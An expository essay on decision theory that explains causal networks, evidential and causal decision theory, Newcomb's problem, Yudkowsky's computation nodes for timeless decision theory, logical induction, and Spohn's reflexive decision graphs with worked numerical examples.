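# Representing an agent's own decision procedure as a node in a causal network

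## Causal networks, expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The agent can be anything with beliefs, preferences and more than one option, such as a person, a firm or a machine. Most decision theorists agree that the agent should weigh each option's possible outcomes by their probability, but they disagree about which probability to use. The disagreement rarely matters in everyday choices, but it does matter when somebody has already predicted what the agent will do, or when a second agent who reasons in exactly the same way faces the same choice.

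One family of answers treats a choice as the result of a calculation. If a predictor has done the same calculation, the prediction and the choice will match for much the same reason that two pocket calculators match when they add the same numbers. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) represents this idea as a causal network with an extra node for the result of the agent's own reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a later version with explicit formulas. Both works came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group in California, and both assume familiarity with some tools from statistics and with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from the 1960s.

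### Nodes, arrows and screening off

A causal network is a directed graph without cycles, meaning that its nodes are connected by arrows and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Each node stands for a variable, such as the weather. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing into it, and a rule gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), the method goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s; the computer scientist Judea Pearl is among those who did most to shape its modern form.

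Yudkowsky's example is a pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. That makes five nodes and five arrows. To find the probability of one complete state of affairs, multiply one number per node. Say the chance of summer is 25%, of no rain in summer 80%, of the sprinkler running in summer 30%, of a damp pavement when only the sprinkler is on 99%, and of a treacherous surface when the pavement is damp 80%. The product is about 4.8%. In general,

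P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

This factorisation is a claim about the world, and it can be false. Under probability theory alone, the chance that the sprinkler is running could depend on both the season and the rain. The graph has no arrow from rain to sprinkler, so that factor depends only on the season. The graph would be wrong if the sprinkler had a rain sensor.

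The Markov condition, by which a node is probabilistically independent of every node not downstream of it given the values of its parents, justifies the omission. In other words, a node's parents screen it off from those other nodes. X screens off Y from Z when, once X is known, learning Y does not change the probability of Z, or in symbols P(Z | X, Y) = P(Z | X). A running sprinkler is some evidence of summer and so of dry weather, but if the season is already known, it is no evidence about rain. Similarly, the rain and the sprinkler together screen off the season from the wetness of the pavement.

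The Markov condition fails when a graph leaves out a common cause of two of its nodes. Yudkowsky imagines a person who rolls a die, writes the number on two slips of paper, and sends one sealed slip to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place a helper rolls a second die and adds the two numbers. A graph that shows only the local die and the total at each place wrongly implies that the totals are independent. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the number on the slips is at least 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5, even though no signal passes between the two places. Adding a node for the first roll, with an arrow to each total, fixes the graph. Yudkowsky's case for a new kind of node, which represents the result of a computation, relies on a similar fix.

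### Seeing and doing

Someone who sees a wet pavement should think it more likely that it has rained, but not if they wet the pavement themselves with a bucket. In that case, the wetness doesn't have its usual causes, so it isn't evidence of them.

Pearl's notation keeps the cases apart. P(rain | wet) is the probability of rain given that one observes a wet pavement: one conditions on the node. P(rain | do(wet)) is its probability given that one makes the pavement wet: one intervenes on the node. To work out the effect of an intervention do(Xₖ = xₖ), cut every arrow into Xₖ, fix Xₖ at the chosen value, and leave all the other probability rules alone. The factorisation then loses exactly one factor, which is why Pearl (2014) calls the result a truncated product:

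P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xₖ = xₖ)) = the product of P(xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ) over every i except k.

The formula holds for combinations of values in which Xₖ equals xₖ; all others have probability zero. In the bucket of water example, the factor for wetness disappears. Season, rain and sprinkler keep their probabilities, but the probability of slipperiness changes.

The difference can be large. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a woman named Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. Bananas have no effect on migraines, and Cheryl cannot feel the deficiency. A colleague who sees her eating a banana should raise the probability of a deficiency from 0.2 to about 0.69 and put the probability of a migraine at about 0.65. On days when she doesn't eat a banana,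 the probability of a migraine is about 0.12. But if the colleague tosses a coin to decide whether Cheryl gets a banana, her chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way.

### Expected utility

A utility is a number representing how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Yudkowsky's illustration, someone assigns a utility of 5 to vanilla ice cream, 10 to chocolate and 0 to nothing. A 10% chance of chocolate then has an expected utility of 1, so that person should swap it for a 30% chance of vanilla, which has 1.5. They should also prefer a 50% chance of chocolate, which has an expected utility of 5, to a 90% chance of vanilla, which has 4.5.

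For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the rule is

EU(a) = the sum over all o of P(o if a) × U(o).

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) interpret "if" differently in the probability of an outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*. EDT, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out in the 1960s, uses the conditional probability P(o | a), so an EDT agent picks the action she would be happiest to learn she had taken. CDT instead uses a probability that reflects only what the action brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces CDT to an idea in a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in print in 1978. They used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do *a*, then *o* would happen". Brian Skyrms and Lewis soon offered their own formulas.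 In causal networks, the natural choice is P(o | do(a)), which matters most for what follows.

Cheryl's breakfast shows why many philosophers moved from EDT to CDT. Suppose a banana gives her 1 unit of utility and a migraine gives her −20. By the evidential formula, eating the banana has an expected utility of about −12 and skipping it about −2.4, so she skips it. By the causal formula, the figures are −4.2 and −5.2, so she eats it. The causal answer seems right, because skipping the banana wouldn't change her potassium level and would only avoid evidence that a migraine is likely.

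### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the causal answer is much harder to accept, and Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers' attention in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who has been right in 99% of such games has already put the million in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. The contents of the box can no longer change.

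| | Box full (predicted: one box) | Box empty (predicted: two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Count each dollar as one unit of utility. An EDT agent conditions on her own act. Given that she takes one box, the closed box is full with probability 0.99; given that she takes two, with probability 0.01. So

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
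- two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in their discussion of EDT. This is a slip, and they have $990,000 for the same gamble a little later.) The predictor need not be anywhere near so good. If she is equally reliable about both kinds of people, any accuracy above 50.05% gives the same verdict.

The evidential calculation breaks down for an agent who is already certain what she will do. Calculating a conditional probability means dividing by the probability of the condition, so an agent who gives zero probability to taking both boxes cannot calculate the expected utility of doing so. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, following Wolfgang Spohn, she will then do whatever she was already sure of doing, however foolish it is.

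A CDT agent intervenes on her act, and no causal path leads from the act to the contents of the box. Whatever probability p she gives to the box being full, it is the same p for both options:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

For every value of p, the expected payoff from taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than from taking one. This is the principle of dominance in numerical form, since the lower row of the table is better by $1,000 in each column. The agent therefore doesn't need to settle on a value for p, though she will expect a low one if she understands her own theory, because she can foresee that she will take both boxes and knows that the predictor probably foresaw it too. If p is 0.01, she expects $11,000 from taking both boxes and $10,000 from taking one.

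People who take one box therefore leave with far more money on average than people who take both. Causal decision theorists accept this but deny that it settles which choice is rational. They argue that the predictor rewards irrational behaviour, and that an agent already facing the boxes can do no better than take both. Some add that it would be rational to develop a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, even though acting on it would still be a mistake.

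### The predisposition node

The causal calculation presupposes a network, and the usual one has a common cause at the top:

Predisposition → Act → Payoff

Predisposition → Prediction → Closed box → Payoff

In Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines the agent's state of mind at 7:00 a.m. and at 7:30 either fills the box or leaves it empty. The agent chooses at 8:00. Her earlier state of mind influences both the prediction and the choice, which is why they agree so often. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show why a causal network needs a third node, the agent's predisposition, to explain this correlation. An arrow from choice to prediction would capture it but would not be causal, since changing the choice would not change the prediction. An arrow from prediction to choice would be no better.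 An EDT agent reasons from her act back to her predisposition, and from there to the contents of the box. CDT instead uses the intervention do(Act), which cuts the arrow from predisposition to act that this reasoning depends on.

Apart from its labels, this network is the same as Cheryl's, with her potassium deficiency in place of the predisposition and her migraine in place of the prediction. Gibbard and Harper held that Newcomb's problem and medical cases of this type have the same structure, and that anyone who eats the banana should also take both boxes. Yudkowsky disputes this by asking what a CDT agent would want to do in advance. Before the predictor has examined the agent, the agent would want to commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the box to be full. Cheryl has no reason to commit to giving up bananas, because doing so would not raise her potassium. A causal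 theorist can accept both points, because committing early is a different act from choosing late. Still, the graph does not show that the prediction depends on how the agent would decide, while the potassium deficiency does not.

The predisposition could be a general temperament, a commitment to a particular decision theory, or the complete state of the agent's brain at seven o'clock, and whether the intervention makes sense depends on which of these it is. Wolfgang Schwarz (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, asks where the predictor's errors come from. The predisposition may completely determine the act, while the predictor sees only imperfect signs of the predisposition. In that case nothing independent of the predisposition ever influences the act, so the agent cannot intervene in the technical sense, although she still makes a choice, as a robot with a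 fixed program does. Alternatively, random electrical fluctuations in her muscles may sometimes make her reach for the other option. Those fluctuations would count as interventions, but she doesn't control them, and she has no reason to evaluate her options by asking how good it would be if one occurred.

Schwarz still defends two-boxing, using a method from Lewis and Skyrms. The agent divides the possibilities into "the box is full" and "the box is empty", values each option under each, and averages the results using her present degrees of belief. Two-boxing still comes out $1,000 ahead, and no arrows have to be cut. One can also treat do(Act) as just a tool for calculating, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper. Either way, the causal verdict is still to take both boxes. The objection counts against a more literal picture, in which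 the agent intervenes on her own network from outside it.

It is also unclear whether she may reason about her predisposition while she is deciding. If she can observe it, and it leaves at least a small chance of acting out of character, then it screens off her act from the prediction. If she finds that she is a one-boxer, the box is 99% likely to be full whatever she does now, so even under the evidential formula, taking both boxes is worth $991,000 and taking one is worth $990,000. This is the "tickle defence" of EDT, named for the urge, or tickle, that the agent notices before acting. It would let Cheryl eat her banana if she could feel a craving. Ellery Eells extended the defence to agents with poor introspection, who treat a tentative decision as evidence about themselves and reconsider until the decision stops changing. He concluded that an EDT agent would also take both boxes in Newcomb's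 problem. Yudkowsky objects that this process is not guaranteed to end.

An agent might instead conclude that she is intervening, so that her predisposition does not influence her act. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that the dispute between the two theories is largely about the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring it about. If an agent is sure that she is intervening, the evidential and causal formulas give the same answer. But it would be odd to be sure of this in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has been right 99% of the time, and presumably most of the people whose choices were predicted also felt that they were choosing freely.

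The tickle defence assumes that the agent can learn her predisposition before she decides. That is plausible for a craving, but much less plausible if the predictor examined how she reasons about boxes and predictors, because she may have to finish that reasoning to find out where it leads. She could have a perfect scan of her brain from seven o'clock and still not know at eight which choice it will produce. She would then have logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the result of a calculation, and the network above has no node for that result.

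## A node for the output of a computation

Yudkowsky lets a node in a causal network stand for the output of a computation, and then represents an agent's decision as a node of this kind. His argument for including such nodes uses a pair of calculators and doesn't depend on anything about agents or predictors.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky imagines one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune. Both will multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment and display the answer, and no signal can pass between them in time. Beforehand, an inspector checks each machine transistor by transistor and concludes that it will do this multiplication correctly. She doesn't do the multiplication, but a trustworthy source tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She gives each number a probability of 0.5 and is sure that the two screens will match.

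To put this in a network, let F be the factory that made both calculators, Cₘ and Cₙ the states of the machines in Mongolia and on Neptune, and Oₘ and Oₙ the numbers on their screens. One can write a causal network as a list of equations, one for each node. Each equation makes the node a function of its parents and, where needed, of a background term u, which covers everything relevant that the graph leaves out. The Markov condition then requires the background terms to be independent of each other. Here are the equations without and with a node Oₚ for the product:

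| Node | Without Oₚ | With Oₚ |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | F = f₁(u₁) | F = f₁(u₁) |
| Machine in Mongolia | Cₘ = f₂(F) | Cₘ = f₂(F) |
| Machine on Neptune | Cₙ = f₃(F) | Cₙ = f₃(F) |
| Product | – | Oₚ = f₄(u₄) |
| Screen in Mongolia | Oₘ = f₅(Cₘ, uₘ) | Oₘ = f₅(Oₚ, Cₘ) |
| Screen on Neptune | Oₙ = f₆(Cₙ, uₙ) | Oₙ = f₆(Oₚ, Cₙ) |

Take the version without Oₚ. The factory explains why the machines are alike, but the inspector has already seen both machines, so the factory has nothing more to tell her. Whatever she still doesn't know about the screens has to go into uₘ and uₙ, which are independent. Therefore

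P(Oₘ = 669186 and Oₙ = 669186 | Cₘ, Cₙ) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The network assigns another 0.25 probability to both screens showing 669168, which leaves 0.5 for the screens showing different results. The inspector would assign 0.5 to each of the two matching results and 0 to a mismatch.

Yudkowsky shows the error with bets. The inspector would gladly pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Mongolia shows 669186, or for one that pays $10 if Neptune shows 669168. The network's probabilities also support buying either ticket. But she wouldn't pay ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 *and* Neptune shows 669168, because it can't win. By the network's probabilities, it is worth $25. A last ticket costs $2 and pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 *or* Neptune shows 669168. One of these must happen, so the ticket guarantees a profit of ten cents. The network gives it only a 0.75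 chance of winning, which makes it worth about $1.58, so anyone who relied on the network would turn it down.

Adding a node for an earlier roll solved the problem for the dice on Mongolia and Neptune. Here there is no earlier physical event to add, since the inspector has seen everything about the machines that matters. An arrow from one screen to the other would make them match, but it would also imply that painting a new number on the Mongolian screen changes the one on Neptune. She doesn't know the product, so Yudkowsky adds a node for it, Oₚ. The background term u₄ now represents her even odds, and both screens take their value from Oₚ. The probability that both show 669186 is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, and the probability of a mismatch is zero. If she also worries that stray radiation might hit a circuit, she can add a separate background term for each screen. Once she knows the product, she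 learns nothing about one screen from a fault in the other.

Someone who instantly saw every consequence of what she knew would not need the extra node. She would deduce 669186 with probability 1 from the state of either machine. Treating the two outputs as independent, which causes trouble for the inspector, would still give her the correct joint probability, since 1 × 1 = 1.

### What the node stands for

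Programmers use "algorithm" for a template whose output can vary with its input. "Multiply" is an algorithm, and so is "multiply by X", where X is a parameter. Setting X to 987 and the input to 678 gives a computation, which has exactly one output. The new node has to represent a computation. If it represented the output of "multiply", it would have no single value, and the outputs of two working calculators given different numbers would seem to contradict each other. Yudkowsky assumes throughout that the same computation always has the same output, wherever and whenever it is run.

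He also makes the node latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. The inspector could find the product with a pocket calculator, with pencil and paper, or in her head, but in each case she would be observing a physical process that she believes is an instance of the computation. If she brings a calculator to Mongolia and it shows 669186, she can infer the value of Oₚ, and from that what the screens in Mongolia and on Neptune will show. Reading the Mongolian screen would also let her infer Oₚ and what the Neptune screen will show.

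Yudkowsky calls Oₚ the "Platonic output", but he denies that the arrows leading out of it represent an abstract object acting on the physical world. Physics has no fundamental object called a calculator either, yet a node with that label makes good predictions. In his account, the reasoner's uncertainty behaves as if the product were a cause. Learning about the product changes what she should expect on the screens, and knowing the product makes the screens independent of each other. So the network mixes uncertainty about physical states with uncertainty about what follows from them.

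To handle the latter, the inspector has to take seriously a world in which 678 × 987 is 669168, which is impossible, though she hasn't found the contradiction yet. Yudkowsky rules out worlds whose contradiction she can already see, such as one in which two reliable machines get different answers to the same multiplication. This reasoning is a good defence of the node as a tool for prediction, because the odds are correct whatever one thinks numbers are. It doesn't yet justify setting the node to a chosen value, which means supposing that a product is different from what it actually is.

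### Whether a fixed number can have a probability

Some statisticians would object much earlier. They hold that 678 × 987 is a fixed value, not a random variable, so it is meaningless to say that it equals 669186 with probability 0.5.

Yudkowsky replies that the same objection would apply to many things to which people readily give probabilities, such as a die that has already been rolled and sealed in an envelope. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, he considers a barrel of 30 red and 10 white balls. The churning of the barrel may be deterministic, and someone with a good enough model could predict the next ball. For everyone else, 75% fairly describes how much they know about whether it will be red. Yudkowsky also tossed a coin to decide which of the two candidate products to print first. He asks whether someone who thinks it makes no sense to give 669186 a probability of 0.5 may at least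 say that the number printed first has an even chance of being right.

His stronger reply applies to anyone who has to act, such as a person forced to choose between two gambles. In one, they are shot if the product is 669186. In the other, they are shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, a 15 in 16 chance of dying. Anyone who hasn't done the multiplication should choose the gamble on the product. (The product is in fact 669186, so they would be shot, but it was still the better choice given what they knew.) Varying the odds of the coin gamble would reveal the probability at which the person is indifferent between the two, which would be close to 0.5. Calculating expected utility requires a probability here, and a person who refuses to name one still has to choose.

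Yudkowsky goes further and appeals to the Dutch book argument, which he takes from Frank Ramsey. Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. Yudkowsky thinks the argument applies equally to beliefs about products, but in its usual form it demands too much of the bettor. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker can construct such bets by knowing a logical fact that the bettor doesn't. If the inspector sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the product is 669186, she loses 50 cents in every possible world, because the product is 669186 in all of them. By this standard, she should have been certain of the answer from the start.

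The same requirement also follows from the laws of probability. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. 1 + 1 = 2 implies every theorem of arithmetic, in the sense that no theorem can be false while it is true. Someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore have to be certain of every theorem.

So the Dutch book argument counts against the 0.5 it was supposed to support. The argument still seems partly right. The inspector can tell without multiplying anything that it is a mistake to pay for the ticket that needs the screens to disagree, but she would have to multiply to tell that selling the 50-cent ticket is a mistake. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that an implication should constrain a person's probabilities only once they have proved it. Under that rule the inspector's 0.5 is acceptable, but the rule doesn't specify what probability she should give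 a statement before she has a proof either way. Neither does timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky treats the question as separate from how an agent should decide, and suggests that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now.

### Logical induction

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can give every sentence of arithmetic a probability and obey all the laws of probability. They state the laws in terms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers: every theorem should have probability 1, and if the axioms prove that two sentences can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true should be the sum of their separate probabilities.

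If a program could compute such probabilities, another program could go through all the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, always keeping the joint probability of everything accepted so far above zero. This would produce a consistent set of sentences that settles every question in arithmetic, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no program can produce such a set. The best a program can do is make guesses that converge on the right probability for each sentence, with no general way to tell how close they are. This rules out a single procedure that is coherent about all of arithmetic, but a program can still do particular calculations, such as multiplying 678 by 987.

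Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks for coherence only in the limit. It treats probabilities as prices in a market that opens once a day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on day *n* means a probability of 0.5 on that day. The rest of the construction has these parts:

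- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day *n* the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.
- A trader is a program that looks at the history of prices each day and places orders to buy and sell. Its running time may grow no faster than some polynomial in *n*.
- To value a trader's holdings on a given day, consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the holdings a value.
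- A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such labellings, never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling.

A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader exploits it. This is the Dutch book standard with a limit on the bookmaker's computing power. Suppose the market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks only what it spends before the theorem appears on the list and gains 50 cents a day after that, so the market does not satisfy the criterion.

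A trader can also profit from sentences that no proof ever settles. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 under every true-or-false labelling that fits the theorem. Yudkowsky's $2.10 ticket works the same way, since one of its two conditions has to hold and the buyer doesn't need to know which.

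It isn't obvious that any market could pass. A sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more. If a trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it will buy or sell at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to vary continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. For many sentences at once, they use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved.

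With this they can choose prices on day *n* so that a given trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, and so at most $1 in total. To handle all traders at once, they list every efficient trader, cap the losses of each, and combine them into a single trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined one could too. They set each day's prices to stop the combined trader, which stops all the others as well. The procedure is computable.

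The criterion alone guarantees that each price converges and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. It also guarantees that some prices become accurate before a proof is found. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For large *n*, the price of the claim that it does so on input *n* will be close to $1 by day *n*, even if running the program on that input would take far longer. And if no efficient method can predict certain very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" will settle near 10 cents until the claim is proved or disproved.

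For the calculators, the prices of "678 × 987 = 669186" and "678 × 987 = 669168" in such a market could supply the probabilities at Oₚ. The certainty that the screens will match comes from the network, which uses one node for both machines. But the market's guarantees concern long sequences of sentences and distant days. The market still meets the criterion if we change its prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days, so the criterion doesn't require a price near 0.5 for one product on one particular morning.

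Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. It wastes computing power, converges slowly, and cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. They also leave unclear how well it handles questions about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.

Some of the slowness is unavoidable. The limiting prices meet both conditions of Mercier and colleagues' theorem, so no program can compute them. A program that could work out, for every sentence, how long to wait before the sentence's price was within a given distance of its limit could also compute the limiting prices, so no such program can exist.

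Ten years later, logical induction is still a standard answer. Levine (2026) recommends it in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey from September 2026, for an agent that has to estimate whether another program will cooperate before it has found a proof. Mercier and colleagues don't cite it in their paper from three months earlier, and they list defining a computable probability function that "learns *logically*" as an open problem. They suggest giving probabilities to sets of sentences that may be inconsistent, which resembles Yudkowsky's talk of impossible worlds. They also consider a much weaker rule, under which someone who has learned A and that A implies B must be certain of B. Both are proposals for further work, and neither yet gives a probability for the result of an unfinished multiplication.

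### Chains of implication

A computation node treats a whole calculation as a single step. Yudkowsky concedes that causal networks are a poor fit when each step of a proof has its own node. Suppose A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, each with some element of chance. Someone who knows A can still learn more about D by finding out about B, unless they already know C. In his pavement example, knowing that it is summer doesn't settle whether the ground is slippery, so it still helps to learn that it has rained. But if A *implies* B, B implies C and C implies D, then knowing A settles D, and learning B or C adds no information about D.

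The two calculators show why this is awkward. Since 8 × 7 = 56, any number ending in 8 multiplied by any number ending in 7 gives a number ending in 6. So the product can't be 669168, and both screens will show 669186. The inspector has known since childhood that 8 × 7 is 56, so if every step in this argument had its own node, with arrows that never fail, the network would give 669186 a probability of 1 before she had thought about last digits. Removing the arrows would make the steps unrelated, and giving them a probability below 1 would represent a valid inference as one that sometimes goes wrong.

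Yudkowsky advises giving B at least as high a probability as A if A implies B, and using one node for both if each implies the other. A third calculator working out 987 × 678 would therefore share the node Oₚ, although strictly it carries out a different computation. Both rules help only with implications that the reasoner has already noticed. He leaves aside how to combine proofs and physical mechanisms efficiently in one network, and therefore also which arrows to draw between computations that seem related without a proof that they are.

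## The agent's own procedure as a node

Yudkowsky proposes that an agent treat her own decision the way the inspector of the two calculators treats the product she hasn't worked out. The agent includes a decision-procedure node, which represents the output of the computation that describes how she decides, and draws arrows from it to her act and to anything else that depends on the same computation. To compare her options, she sets this node to each possible value and lets the value of her act's node follow.

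### Why a decision needs parents

An intervention on the act cuts every arrow into it, which can make the decision look as if it came from nowhere. Pearl also writes interventions another way, keeping the arrows into the act and adding a parent that stands for the decision to interfere. This parent can take the value "idle", which leaves the act to its usual causes, or "set to x" for any x. Conditioning on "set to x" gives the same probabilities as do(x), but the new node has no parents, so the network still doesn't show what caused the decision.

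Yudkowsky accepts a node without parents as long as its omitted causes affect the rest of the network only through that node. In his pavement network, the season has no parents. The tilt of the Earth causes the seasons, but leaving it out does no harm as long as it affects the pavement only through the season. Human decisions seldom meet this condition, because people respond to almost everything they know. Suppose someone tests whether wetting the pavement affects rain. If she chooses when to wet it, she will probably wait for a dry day, and her results will suggest that wetting the pavement prevents rain. She can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments by coin or by a pseudo-random program for the same reason. A clever enough physicist might predict the coin, but that doesn't matter if the forces that move it are unrelated to the patients'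 health. The researchers can see that they need a coin only because they think of their own decisions as having causes.

In Newcomb's problem, the causes of the decision matter because the predictor has studied them. Yudkowsky argues that these causes should include a computation. He imagines a player, Andy, who runs on a computer and can be copied exactly. At seven o'clock the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They play the copy the same recorded instructions that Andy will hear, and put the million in the closed box if the copy takes only that box. Andy chooses at eight. Someone who knew Andy's complete state at seven, but couldn't work out what he would choose, would still expect the two choices to match. As with the calculators, the known physical state doesn't screen off one output from the other, so the network needs a node for the computation's result.

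### Act, make-up or output

*Decision theory* (Salamon, 2009) compares three nodes an agent could set: her physical act, her physical make-up, and the output of her algorithm. Her make-up, which Salamon calls her "innards", is the circuitry between her senses and her movements. In each case, the agent's options are the node's possible values, and she works out their consequences by Pearl's method. She therefore has to assume that, given what she already knows, the node is independent of everything that isn't downstream of it.

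| Node the agent sets | What varies with it | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Physical effects of the act | Takes both boxes |
| Make-up | Physical effects of her circuitry, including her act and any scan of her brain | Takes one box |
| Output | Her act, accurate predictions of it, and the acts of others who run the same algorithm | Takes one box |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who sets her act is a causal decision theorist. An agent who sets her make-up one-boxes because she reasons that one-boxing circuitry would have shown up in the predictor's scan and caused the predictor to fill the box. An agent who sets the output of her algorithm also one-boxes, because she supposes that the predictor has worked through the same algorithm.

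Salamon separates the last two agents with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player probably runs the agent's algorithm but has never been able to scan her. The agent who sets the output cooperates because she expects the other player's act to vary with hers, while the agent who sets her make-up defects because her circuitry has no physical effect on the other player.

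The make-up node is also coarser than the output node, which concerns the answer to one question. An agent with different circuitry might behave differently in many other situations, and she would have to take those differences into account just to decide which box to take. But circuitry is an ordinary physical cause, so an agent who sets her make-up doesn't have to suppose that a computation has an output other than its actual one.

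### Spohn's reflexive decision graphs

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, also looks for a common cause of the act and the prediction, but he wants to stay within causal decision theory. He had defended two-boxing since 1976 and accepted the usual explanation that the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find that explanation self-pitying. In his new account, the common cause is the agent's decision, which he treats as a state of mind separate from the act.

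He starts with ordinary *decision graphs*. These are causal networks with two kinds of node: action nodes, which the agent controls directly and which have no parents, and occurrence nodes for everything else. The usual graph for Newcomb's problem is

Act → Payoff

Prediction → Payoff

and an agent who uses it takes both boxes. If the graph also had an arrow from act to prediction, nobody would dispute that she should take one. That arrow looks like backwards causation, which Spohn considers absurd. He nevertheless defends the graph that contains it, and argues that the arrow has a different meaning.

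His clearest example is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention, and the reward depends only on the scan. By noon she will have no reason to drink, and if she foresees this, it seems she can't form the intention.

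An ordinary decision graph for this puzzle has nodes for drinking, illness, the scan and the reward. It has none for the intention, because the agent uses the graph to form that intention. Spohn adds a *decision node*, whose values are whole decision situations, which consist of the agent's beliefs and desires together with the intention they lead to. The result is a *reflexive decision graph*. Each action node has exactly one parent, a decision node, and each decision node has at least one action node among its children. A decision may cover several acts and come long before them. It may also have effects other than acts, and Spohn says his argument depends entirely on this. He points out that people's intentions show in their faces and gestures as well as in what they do.

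If the agent makes up her mind before midnight, the graph is

Decision → Drinking → Illness

Decision → Scan → Reward

Spohn concludes that the agent should decide to drink the toxin, since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness. Deciding includes refusing to reconsider, so she drinks it at noon. If she puts off the decision until noon, she hasn't done what the scientist asked. The decision then has no arrow to the scan, and she should not drink.

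Eells had already put a decision node into Newcomb's problem. In his graph, some unidentified common cause influences both the decision and the prediction. As in the tickle defence, the agent's knowledge of her own decision situation screens off her act from the prediction, so she takes both boxes. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause:

Decision → Act → Payoff

Decision → Prediction → Payoff

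Every arrow here is an ordinary causal one. If the agent decides to take one box, her decision causes the predictor to fill it. So a causal decision theorist should take one box.

This doesn't make Spohn an evidential decision theorist. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, he would still advise people who want to smoke to do so. He would advise against it only if the desire itself caused cancer. In that case a rational person shouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

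Spohn uses two operations to turn the reflexive graph back into an ordinary one. *Reduction* removes a node and adds arrows to preserve the dependencies that ran through it. If A causes C and C causes B, removing C leaves an arrow from A to B. If C causes both A and B, removing it leaves an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later. *Truncation* then cuts every arrow into an action node, as an intervention does. In Newcomb's problem the prediction comes before the act, so plain reduction would leave an arrow from prediction to act. Truncation would then cut that arrow, which would return the agent to the two-boxing graph.

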